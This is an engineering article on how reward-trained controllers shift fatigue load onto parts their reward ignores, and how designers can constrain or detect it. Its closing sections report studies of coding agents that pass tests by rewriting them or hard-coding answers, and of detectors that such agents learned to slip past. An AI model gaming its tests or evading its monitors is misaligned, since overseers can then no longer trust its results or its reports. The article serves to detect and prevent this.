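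The bounds η_low and η_high change during training because nobody knows in advance how long a given tool can last. After each episode, the program takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of tool life in up to 500 recent successful episodes and moves the bounds a fifth of the way towards them. Suppose the bounds start at 100 and 500 repetitions. A tool life of 300 then earns half a point. If the robot improves and the bounds rise to 300 and 1,100, the same life earns nothing, so the robot still has a reason to improve. But each extra repetition is now worth half as much relative to the task reward.

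Wu and colleagues also tried a fixed reward of 1 − 1/η, where η is the tool's life in repetitions, but it improved tool life much less. This reward is nearly flat for durable tools, since raising η from 1,000 to 8,000 adds less than 0.001.

Training on the life score maximises average life across episodes, when it should minimise average damage. Suppose one policy gives the tool an estimated life of 100 repetitions in half of its episodes and 1,900 in the other half, always by stressing the same element. The average is 1,000, but with repeated use the tool would last only about 190 repetitions, because the harsh episodes do nearly all the damage. A policy that always gives a life of 500 would score lower, but the tool would last much longer. Averaging each element's damage over many episodes before finding the most damaged element would correct this.

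The trained robots made their tools last longer. In simulation, a robot arm pushed a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet with four differently shaped tools. The tools lasted on average 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as with a robot trained only on the task. For opening a door, they lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long with the two tools tested. The paper's abstract gives 8.01 as the largest gain in simulation, but its introduction gives 12.54, which matches none of the reported results, so 8.01 is the figure to use.

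Wu and colleagues then transferred the policies to a real arm and counted how many times it completed the task before the tool broke, averaging three trials for each entry:

| Task and tool | Trained on the task alone | Trained on tool life as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 | Over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 | Over 3 times |
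| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6 times |

"Over" means they stopped the test before the tool broke. They had cut small notches into the tools to make them fail sooner, so the gains are more informative than the counts. The broken tools had cracked close to where the simulation predicted the shortest life. Performance fell only slightly. The cylinder ended up at about the same distance from its target, and in simulation every attempt to open the door succeeded.

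A simpler reward that penalised torque at the end of the arm did badly with tool 2 and was far behind with tool 4. The robot chose contact points that needed little torque but put high stress on weak parts of the tool.

The life reward covers only the tool and has no term for the robot's joints or the door handle. Pushing with a sturdier part of the tool could mean pushing farther from the wrist, which would lengthen the lever arm and increase the torque on the wrist joint. Wu and colleagues did not report joint loads, so their results cannot show whether the longer tool life came with more load on the arm.

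### Limits on known loads

Constrained reinforcement learning gives each known load a limit instead of a price. The aim is to

maximise J(π, R) subject to J(π, Cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every part i

where J is the expected total under policy π, R is the reward, Cᵢ is the damage to part i at each step, and dᵢ is its limit. A common training method turns each limit into a penalty. The penalty's weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while the policy stays below it.

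For fatigue, limits can be easier to choose than prices. A design life of 20 years allows each part 5% damage a year, whatever it costs to replace. None of the three controllers in the earlier example would meet that limit. A machine kept within such limits loses any energy, speed or comfort it could have gained only by exceeding one.

Load can still shift freely onto any part that is below its limit, as Åstrand and colleagues' cap on blade loads allowed. A limit on expected damage also lets a controller use ten times its allowance in one run out of ten if it does no damage in the others. A part without a limit has no protection. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constrained learning merely replaces the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing constraints and weights. This is slightly overstated for fatigue, where the limits can be set from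 the design life, but the designer still has to know which parts to list.

*Load Limiting Control for Component Life Extension* (Mballo, Walters and Prasad, 2025) shows that a strict load limit can block a control input that a pilot may need to avoid a collision. Its controller, which is not learned, protects a helicopter's pitch links, the rods that set the angle of the rotor blades. It uses a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the control input that would bring the once-per-turn load on a link up to a chosen limit. The difference between that input and the pilot's is the *control margin*. The system can either block inputs beyond the margin or display the margin and let the pilot decide.

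Mballo and colleagues simulated a helicopter similar to the Black Hawk at 120 knots, with a load limit of 350 pounds. When the pilot's input called for a nose angle of about 20 degrees, the helicopter still reached it, but later than without the limit. The load slightly exceeded the limit at one point because the model is approximate. The controls also chattered near the limit. When the input called for a rate of rotation instead, the helicopter's response was much weaker. They explain that the limit was close to the load in steady flight, and that the pitch links have to carry once-per-turn loads for the helicopter to manoeuvre at all.

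This scheme does not affect gentle manoeuvres, which is its main advantage over a permanent penalty on load. But it limits only one frequency of load on one component. Loads that repeat two or more times per turn can grow, and so can loads elsewhere in the rotor. The scheme also does not limit the number of load cycles, so a pilot who follows the display may hold the load just below 350 pounds for a long time. Mballo and colleagues measured the load but did not calculate the fatigue damage.

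### Giving the controller less room

For parts that nobody can measure, the simplest precaution is to reduce the controller's *authority*, the range over which it can move the actuators. The learned controller might add a correction to a conventional one:

action = conventional action + correction, with |correction| ≤ δ

Training still maximises the original reward, but only within this range. The method relies on smaller movements putting less extra load on the unknown parts. How much benefit is lost depends on how much of it comes from large movements. Hummel and colleagues' pitch controllers suggest that the loss can be modest, since half of the added pitching gave 87% of the reduction in the blades' damage-equivalent load (DEL). However, these controllers reduced pitching by not responding to small loads, whereas a simple cap on the blade angle would cut the large corrections that matter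 most for fatigue.

A limit on the size of the correction does not protect against resonance. A structure with a damping ratio of 0.5% responds about 100 times as strongly to a force at its natural frequency as to the same force applied slowly. At that frequency, a correction of a tenth of a degree can move the tower as much as a slow correction of 10 degrees would. A designer can filter resonant frequencies out of the correction, but this again requires knowing about them. Small movements can also do harm without resonance, as when a blade bearing doesn't roll far enough to draw in lubricant.

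### Staying close to a trusted controller

Another approach is to penalise the new controller for reaching situations that a trusted controller rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues base this penalty on a definition of a reasonable proxy. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if their correlation, r, is positive over the states and actions that the trusted controller visits. Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted controller.

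The definition fits load displacement well. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the trusted policy as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward. An ordinary turbine controller never causes the extra pitch-drive wear that comes from pitching each blade separately, so a reward based on blade load alone may track the turbine's overall damage closely. The correlation breaks down when a new controller starts pitching the blades separately.

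Training then maximises

proxy return − λ · √χ²

The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two controllers visit each combination of state and action. If these shares are μ for the new controller and μ₀ for the trusted one, then

χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

The χ² divergence heavily penalises visits to states that the trusted controller rarely enters. Suppose the trusted controller spends 1% of its time near a resonance and the new one spends 10%. If all other states are treated as one, χ² is 0.82. If the trusted controller spends only 0.01% of its time there and the new one still spends 10%, χ² rises to 99.8. The KL divergence, which is more common in language-model training, rises only from 0.14 to 0.60.

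Comparing the states that policies visit also detects slow drift, which comparing individual actions can miss. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetic patient, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at any moment, but over time the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

The penalty comes from a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the trusted controller, let G be the gain in the proxy, and let r be the correlation. The true gain is then at least

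(G − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case:

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

The formula comes from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes rG. The shift in behaviour has a total size of √χ², of which G lies in the direction of the proxy, so by Pythagoras's theorem the part perpendicular to it has size √(χ² − G²). At worst, all of that perpendicular part reduces the uncorrelated part of the true reward.

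With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of G = 0.4, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125 standard deviations, and Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees at least 0.14. If χ² rises to 1 and the proxy gain stays the same, both lower bounds become negative, so neither guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model and on traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators like those Pan and colleagues had used. In their insulin task, the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, while the true reward is the patient's health. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

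| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task. Training on the true reward improved on the trusted policy, and the penalty kept about 85% of that improvement in traffic and insulin but only 16% in the epidemic task. The method can lose this much of the improvement when good behaviour looks very different from trusted behaviour. These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not have.

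Liu and colleagues train against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, although Liu and colleagues' method is designed to optimise that score. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in a machine could be the loads on listed parts. It did best when that assumption held, but its scores fell when the evaluation included features missing from training. The scores of the version without a feature list hardly changed, so that version looks safer for protecting parts that the designer may have overlooked.

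Neither guarantee covers combinations of state and action that never occur under the trusted controller, where χ² is infinite and the true reward could be anything. A conventional turbine controller always responds to a given state with the same blade angles, so any different response falls outside both guarantees. The designer would have to start with a trusted controller that already pitches the blades separately, or add small random movements to the conventional one. In practice, a second neural network estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state than the trusted controller does, and it can miss rare states. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly greatly reduced visits to unfamiliar states.

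The guarantee is also relative to the trusted controller. If that controller already overloads a gearbox, the guarantee is only that the machine as a whole will do no worse than it does under that controller.

### Penalising side effects

A side-effect penalty compares the condition of the machine with what it would have been under a baseline, such as the conventional controller:

reward = proxy − β · Σ |signal − baseline signal|

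The sum could include every strain, vibration and temperature reading on the machine, even those nobody has linked to wear. Laidlaw and colleagues mention such methods, called impact regularisation, as an alternative to their own but do not test them.

The method assumes that harm to an omitted part shows up in some recorded signal. A crack growing in a part with no sensor would leave the penalty unchanged. The method also assumes that the designer can estimate the baseline signal in the same wind or traffic. It reduces performance because it penalises improvements too: a 10% fall in tower vibration incurs the same penalty as a 10% rise. Penalising only increases would fix this for vibration, but for some signals the harmful direction is unclear.

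### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward has weights w* on a list of features, the probability of choosing a proxy is proportional to

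exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

where a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns the chosen proxy into a probability distribution over true rewards. A feature that never varied in training could have almost any weight, because no weight on it would have changed the behaviour.

A robot can sample plausible reward weights and choose the plan with the best worst-case reward across them. Suppose a turbine controller was trained in a simulation with a rigid tower, so the weight on each unit of tower load could be 0 or −5, while each unit of blade relief is worth 1. One plan gives 3 units of blade relief and adds 1 unit of tower load, so it is worth either 3 or −2. Another gives 2 units of relief and adds no tower load, so it is worth 2 either way. The controller chooses the second plan, which gives up one unit of blade relief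 unnecessarily if tower load turns out not to matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on maps where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding grass. The training map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5% of each test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design usually went around it. Inverse reward design still worked when the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square instead of a label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot did worse because inverse reward design had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the raw readings,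 and the labels are not a linear function of those readings.

The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. A designer who knows that extra load never helps can rule out positive weights on it, which removes some of this excess caution. The method takes a lot of computing because it must solve planning problems to work out what each proxy would lead to. It also fails if no combination of the listed features comes close to the true reward. For example, a list that included average tower load but not the size of the load cycles could not represent fatigue.

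For load displacement, the method's most important gap concerns parts that the controller did affect in training. If the designer watched the pitch drives move and still gave them no weight, the method counts this as evidence that their wear matters little. It would therefore offer little protection against the extra pitching in Coquelet and colleagues' turbine, where the drives were in use throughout training.

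## How can shifted load be detected before something breaks?

Engineers can detect shifted load by simulating the loads on parts that the reward leaves out before the controller runs a real machine, and by monitoring those parts with sensors and inspections afterwards. At least one of these checks has to stay out of the reward, since a controller trained on a measurement may learn to improve the reading without protecting the part. Waiting for breakdowns is much slower, because even a doubled failure rate takes hundreds of machine-years to detect.

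### Two controllers in the same wind

The most direct check is to run the old and new controllers through identical simulated conditions and compare the damage to every part. Both controllers have to meet the same gusts at the same moments, not just the same average wind, because variation in the wind can hide a small difference in damage.

Suppose a tower's damage-equivalent load (DEL) varies by 10% (one standard deviation) between ten-minute winds, and an engineer wants to know the average change with a standard error of one percentage point. If the two controllers run in different winds, the difference between two runs has a variance of 2 · 10² = 200, so the engineer needs 200 runs with each. If they run in the same winds and their loads have a correlation of 0.95, the variance is only

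2 · 10² · (1 − 0.95) = 10

and ten runs with each are enough.

*Data-Driven Modeling Approaches for Optimal Control and Control Co-Design* (2025) uses a set-up of this kind to compare two computer models of a floating turbine. The study runs each model ten times at each of six average wind speeds from 8 to 18 m/s and compares the DELs at the tower base. An engineer could use the same 60 wind inputs to compare two controllers, but would also need the DELs for every other part.

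A plain average of DELs across wind speeds understates fatigue damage, because damage rises much faster than load. Suppose a glass-fibre blade has a DEL of 1 for 90% of the time and 2 for the rest. The plain average is 1.1, but with an exponent of 10 for glass fibre, the constant load that would do the same damage is (0.9 + 0.1 · 2¹⁰)^(1/10) = 1.59. A controller that reduces the load on the blade in common winds but increases it in rare ones could lower the plain average and still shorten the blade's life.

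The test simulation should model more of the machine than the training simulation did. If the tower was rigid during training, it must be flexible in the test. For the pitch drives and bearings, the engineer should count swings by size, because the actuator duty cycle is a doubtful measure of wear.

Because damage grows much faster than load, even a 3% rise in a damage-equivalent load deserves attention. But a test of 40 loads, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce two false alarms on average even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the flagged cases in new winds will usually separate false alarms from real shifts.

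### Watching the loads during training

The engineer can repeat the comparison during training. At regular intervals, the program freezes the controller, runs it in a fixed set of test winds, and plots each unrewarded load against the proxy reward. At first an unrewarded load may fall or stay level as the reward rises, because the controller is still removing waste. The warning sign is an unrewarded load that starts to climb while the reward keeps improving.

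Checking for shifted load need not add much work. Coquelet and colleagues already stopped every 500 learning steps to calculate the blade DEL. They could have calculated other DELs at the same points for any part their simulation included.

One high reading may be chance, so the engineer should check whether later readings confirm it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to language models. A monitor checks three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced points in a training run, then takes the earliest suspicious point that later points support as the start of the reward hacking. The points are about a fifteenth of the run apart, so the estimate can't be more precise than that.

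The check also has to use the full-size network, because Pan and colleagues found that larger networks can switch abruptly to behaviour that smaller ones never show.

### Sensors that the controller never learns from

A *held-out sensor* is one whose readings the designer keeps out of the reward, such as a strain gauge at the tower base. Software can turn its readings into a damage total with a rainflow count.

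The operator can switch between the old and new controllers at random, perhaps every hour, and compare periods with similar wind. Comparing the months before and after the new controller starts can mislead, because one season may be windier than the next. Random switching is still less precise than simulation, since no two hours bring the same gusts.

Comparing loads under two controllers is still faster than waiting for failures. If the damage-equivalent load (DEL) varies by 30% between similar ten-minute periods, measuring the difference between the controllers with a standard error of one percentage point takes 1,800 periods with each, or 25 days in total. Neighbouring periods resemble each other, so the test would take longer in practice, but probably not years. A test this precise would clearly detect even the 7% rise in load that doubles the rate of damage in glass fibre.

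A sensor detects only what changes its reading, so a gauge that responds to fore-aft bending can miss sideways sway, and a gauge on one blade can miss a fault in another.

### Estimating loads without a sensor

*Virtual load sensing* estimates a load from quantities that are easier to measure. The estimate usually comes from a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation trained on detailed simulations. Bellini and colleagues built one for farms of floating 15-megawatt turbines. It predicts damage-equivalent loads for the tower base, the blade root, the yaw bearing and the three fairleads, where the mooring lines meet the platform.

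Simulating a whole wind farm takes a lot of computing, so Bellini and colleagues trained the surrogate in two stages. First, they trained a neural network on 25,515 simulations of a single turbine, some with strong turbulence to imitate a wake. Its inputs were the wind speed, wind direction, turbulence, yaw angle, and the height, period and direction of the waves. They then used 2,700 simulations of four turbines in each other's wakes to train a second model to correct the first one's errors. They tried two versions, a neural network and a statistical method called Gaussian process regression, which also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

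They tested the surrogate on four simulations of a 32-turbine farm, all with an average wind speed of 8 m/s. The table gives the average percentage error in the DEL with a neural network as the second stage. "Familiar conditions" means simulations of the same kind as those in the training data.

| Load | Familiar conditions, both stages | 32-turbine farms, first stage only | 32-turbine farms, both stages |
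|---|---|---|---|
| Tower base | 4.3 | 12.0 to 16.0 | 5.3 to 9.9 |
| Blade root | 2.0 | 1.6 to 4.6 | 1.2 to 7.5 |
| Yaw bearing | 4.1 | 8.8 to 10.0 | 5.6 to 10.5 |
| Fairlead 1 | 6.3 | 8.0 to 12.7 | 8.2 to 11.3 |
| Fairlead 2 | 9.6 | 15.7 to 23.7 | 17.4 to 23.8 |
| Fairlead 3 | 9.8 | 14.6 to 36.7 | 20.0 to 37.9 |

The surrogate was less accurate on the large farms for nearly every load. The second stage improved the tower estimates on all four farms but worsened the blade estimates on three. The large errors at fairleads 2 and 3 matter less because those lines carry much smaller loads. Damage scales with the fourth power of the load range (m = 4), so a range one-fifth as large does 1/625 of the damage.

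Even the better estimates are rough when converted to damage, because the conversion magnifies any error in the DEL. Averaging over many periods reduces random errors, and a bias that is the same under two controllers cancels out when the engineer compares them.

The surrogate's uncertainty estimates were reliable for the tower but not for the blades. About 95% of the true values should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction. With Gaussian process regression, 99% did for the tower but only 66% for the blades. An alarm set at two standard deviations would therefore go off about a third of the time for a blade whose load had not changed.

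The surrogate's main advantage is speed. It uses two neural networks to estimate the loads on all 32 turbines in under half a millisecond, so a controller or an alarm can use it continuously.

Bellini and colleagues also used the surrogate to predict how wake steering changes the loads in a row of three turbines when the front two are turned by up to 20 degrees. Predicted farm power rose with the angle, and so did the blade DEL summed over the three turbines, because the turbines behind met faster wind. The summed tower DEL fell until the angle reached about 10 degrees and started to rise beyond about 12. An operator who monitored only the towers would therefore see 10 degrees of steering as an improvement in both power and load, although the total blade DEL would already have risen.

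### Why a surrogate can fail under a new controller

A surrogate learns how loads relate to its inputs while a particular controller runs the machine. A new controller can change that relationship, but the surrogate will keep using the old relationship to estimate loads.

Suppose that under the old controller a gust of size g makes the rotor speed vary by g and loads the tower by 2g. A surrogate trained on this data estimates the tower load as twice the speed variation. The new controller pitches the blades harder to hold the speed steady, so the speed varies by only 0.5g, but the pitching rocks the tower and raises its load to 2.4g. The surrogate now estimates a load of g, half the old load, although the actual load has risen by 20%.

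A fatigue surrogate that ignores the controller cannot detect load shifted by a change of controller. In *On long-term fatigue damage estimation for a floating offshore wind turbine*, Liu, Ferri and colleagues (2023) estimate fatigue in a tower base and a mooring line from wind speed, wave height and wave period. Their surrogate needs about a tenth of the usual simulations and estimates long-term damage to within 0.2%. But it is based on a turbine model linearised around a steady operating point, and none of its inputs describe what the controller does, so it gives the same estimate for the same wind and waves even if someone installs a different controller.

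Bellini and colleagues' surrogate includes the yaw angle but not blade pitch, so it can reflect the effect of wake steering but not of individual pitch control (IPC). Even with yaw included, the first network's error at fairlead 3 rose from 15% to 37% when the turbines switched from facing the wind to steering their wakes in the same average wind and sea conditions. The errors for the tower and blades stayed about the same or fell.

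The remedy is to train the surrogate on a wide range of control actions and include those actions among its inputs. Bellini and colleagues point out that collecting such data on a real farm may mean running turbines at settings that reduce power or increase loads, which a commercial operator would find hard to justify. They suggest wind-tunnel tests instead, which can reproduce ten minutes of full-scale operation in about ten seconds. After any change of controller, the operator should check the surrogate against a few physical sensors before trusting it again.

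### Balancing forces and energy

Engineers can also calculate the load on a component they don't measure, because forces and energy have to add up. In a fuel cell hybrid vehicle, for example, the battery's power at any moment is the power demand minus the fuel cell's output, after allowing for losses. Engineers can use this to track the battery's charge and count its cycles without a sensor on the battery.

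The same reasoning works for forces. The forces at the blade roots, together with the weight and acceleration of the rotor and the machinery behind it, determine the force on top of the tower. If the measured tower force differs from the calculated force, the engineer has overlooked a load or a sensor is wrong. The force balance holds no matter who or what controls the machine, so it can keep working where a surrogate fails.

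Measurement error limits how small a loss a power balance can detect. Suppose a drivetrain receives 5,000 kilowatts and delivers 4,700, and the engineer expects losses of 280. The unexplained 20 kilowatts could be heat from an overloaded bearing. But if each power measurement has an error of 1%, the difference between them has an error of about 69 kilowatts, which is too large for the engineer to detect a 20-kilowatt loss.

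A force balance also misses loads that cancel, such as those from two robot arms squeezing a box too hard. Averaging can hide fatigue in the same way, so the forces have to balance at each instant, not just on average over an hour.

### Looking at the parts

Inspection can find kinds of damage that nobody thought to model. A technician may find false brinelling in a blade bearing, metal particles in the grease or a crack in a weld, regardless of what the sensors recorded. The list of parts that each actuator pushes against shows where to look first.

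Inspection detects damage rather than load, so it reveals a problem later than a good sensor would. A part can use up much of its fatigue life before a crack is large enough to see. The interval between inspections was also set for the old rate of damage. If a new controller might have doubled that rate, the operator should halve the interval until there is evidence that it hasn't.

### How long it takes to notice more failures

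Suppose a part normally fails on 1% of machines each year, and a new controller raises this to 2%. The operator knows the normal rate well, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change.

The number of failures, X, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. If the expected number of failures is μ, √X is roughly normal, with a mean of √μ and a standard deviation of ½ regardless of μ.

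Over T machine-years, the operator expects 0.01T failures at the normal rate and 0.02T at the doubled rate. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above √(0.01T). For an 80% chance of detection, √(0.02T) has to lie 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm level. So

√(0.02T) − √(0.01T) = ½ · (1.645 + 0.842) = 1.243

√T = 1.243 / (0.1414 − 0.1) ≈ 30

T ≈ 900 machine-years

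That is nine years for a farm of 100 turbines. The operator would expect 9 failures at the normal rate and 18 at double that rate, and would raise the alarm at 15. The exact Poisson probabilities are about 4% for a false alarm and 79% for detection, which are close to the targets.

Less favourable cases take much longer. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 3,100 machine-years. If the normal rate is unknown and the operator has to compare machines under the old controller with an equal number under the new one, detecting a doubling takes about 1,800 machine-years in each group.

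The calculation also assumes that the failure rate changes at once, but fatigue takes time to build up. If a new controller cuts a tower's life from 40 years to 20, there may be no extra failures in the first five years, even though damage accumulates twice as fast. By the time the failures are noticeable, many surviving machines will have lost much of their remaining life.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

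When nobody can measure the true objective, an engineer can look for controllers that behave differently from a trusted one. Pan and colleagues turned this into a test called Polynomaly, using policies from their traffic and epidemic simulations. A detector receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and must classify each other policy as acceptable or problematic.

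The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compare the probabilities it gives to each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both standard measures of distance between probability distributions. The policy's score is either the average distance over the run or the range of distances.

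The table lists each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
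| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked on every task, and each scored below 60% on at least one. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a single pair changes the AUC by nearly five percentage points.

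Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged every policy would score the same, because seven of the ten are problematic. The range detector's scores on two other tasks also match what flagging every policy would achieve.

Distance from a trusted policy is an unreliable sign of harm because a better controller also behaves differently. A turbine controller that learned to reduce the load on every part at once would also set off the alarm. These distances would also work poorly for most turbine controllers. If the trusted controller and the new one each always choose a fixed blade angle in a given state, any difference between the two angles gives both distances their highest value, whether it is a hundredth of a degree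 or ten degrees. The engineer would have to compare the angles directly.

### What detectors of cheating in code can do

Researchers have made faster progress with coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. They sometimes pass tests by rewriting them or hard-coding the expected answers. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and had another language model label most of the shortcuts. Their detector combines numbers that the agent's network computes while writing the code with simple features of the finished files. On problems it had not seen, it reached an average AUC of 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds per attempt.

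Their most useful result for machines is that training a detector only on successful shortcuts can make it bad at spotting attempted ones. In tasks where the agent could edit the tests, detectors that read the network's internal numbers had AUCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 at picking out attempted shortcuts when they had learned only from those that fooled the tests. Detectors of the same kind that learned from attempts, whether or not they worked, had AUCs of 0.96 or more. Training a turbine detector on breakdowns would be the equivalent mistake, because most overloaded machines have not broken yet and the detector would learn to treat them as healthy.

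The experiment made cheating unusually common because the agent was instructed to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With more neutral instructions and no permission to edit the tests, it took shortcuts only about 1% of the time. The high AUC therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform on ordinary agents.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to detect cheating in records of agents working at the command line. Given the agents' reasoning as well as their commands, the detector caught 83% of the cheating with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector that uses written reasoning can't work the same way on a machine, because a blade-pitch network produces none.

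| What the detector could read | AUC | Cheating caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 83% |
| Actions only, after training on both | 0.621 | 9% |
| Actions only, in training and testing | 0.763 | 23% |

The actions contain more evidence than this small network found. Belenky and colleagues cite results in which large language models read similar records without the reasoning and reached an average AUC of 0.917. But those models still caught only 44% of the cheating at the same false-alarm rate.

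Using such detectors on machines has other obstacles. Shifted load is harder to label than a deleted test, which is a distinct act, because load can shift by any amount and each blade movement may look normal. Nobody has a set of labelled load shifts nearly as large as the one for code. Paired simulations could produce one, but an engineer who had them could also calculate the damage directly and would have less need of a detector.

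### A check that becomes part of the reward

When a check reveals extra load on a part, adding that load to the reward encourages the controller to protect the part, but it also means that low readings are no longer independent evidence that the part is safe. A controller trained to produce low readings from a tower's strain gauge may do so by reducing the load, or by turning fore-aft bending into sideways sway that the gauge doesn't measure.

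Jiang and colleagues saw a detector lose its value in this way when they used it to penalise a coding agent. The detector was a simple one based on the words in the agent's code. During training, its AUC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than guessing. The agent had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector now missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. A second detector, not used in training, still flagged 96% of them.

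A detector can remain accurate when it is used in the reward. When Jiang and colleagues used their own detector as a strong penalty, it remained accurate, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. A simple detector based on code structure also remained accurate for the 240 training steps they tested. But nobody could have known which detectors had failed without a separate check.

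*The Verification Horizon* (2026) also used its monitor to correct a coding agent's reward. This cut solutions that passed by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% of attempts on average, and raised honest passes from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the agent had got worse. However, these figures rely on the same monitor to identify cheating, so they leave out any shortcut it can't recognise. The paper warns that a model may discover new shortcuts as it improves.

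Testing a detector before training is not enough to show that it will keep working. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy once it affected the reward. Language models that took no part in the training also became worse at detecting the cheating, apparently because they shared weaknesses with the monitor used in training.

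A held-out check should work on a different principle from the measurement in the reward, because two strain gauges at the same spot miss the same loads. If the reward uses a strain gauge, the check could be an accelerometer higher up the tower, a force balance or a regular inspection. When the check shows a problem serious enough to include in the reward, the engineer should add that measurement and set up a new held-out check to replace it.

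Even a measurement that never enters the reward becomes a less reliable check if engineers keep using it to reject controllers. Suppose a test misses 5% of harmful controllers, and a team trains 20 harmful ones in turn, discarding each one that fails. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team should record how many controllers it has tried, and retest the one that passes in new winds and with a sensor that played no part in choosing it.
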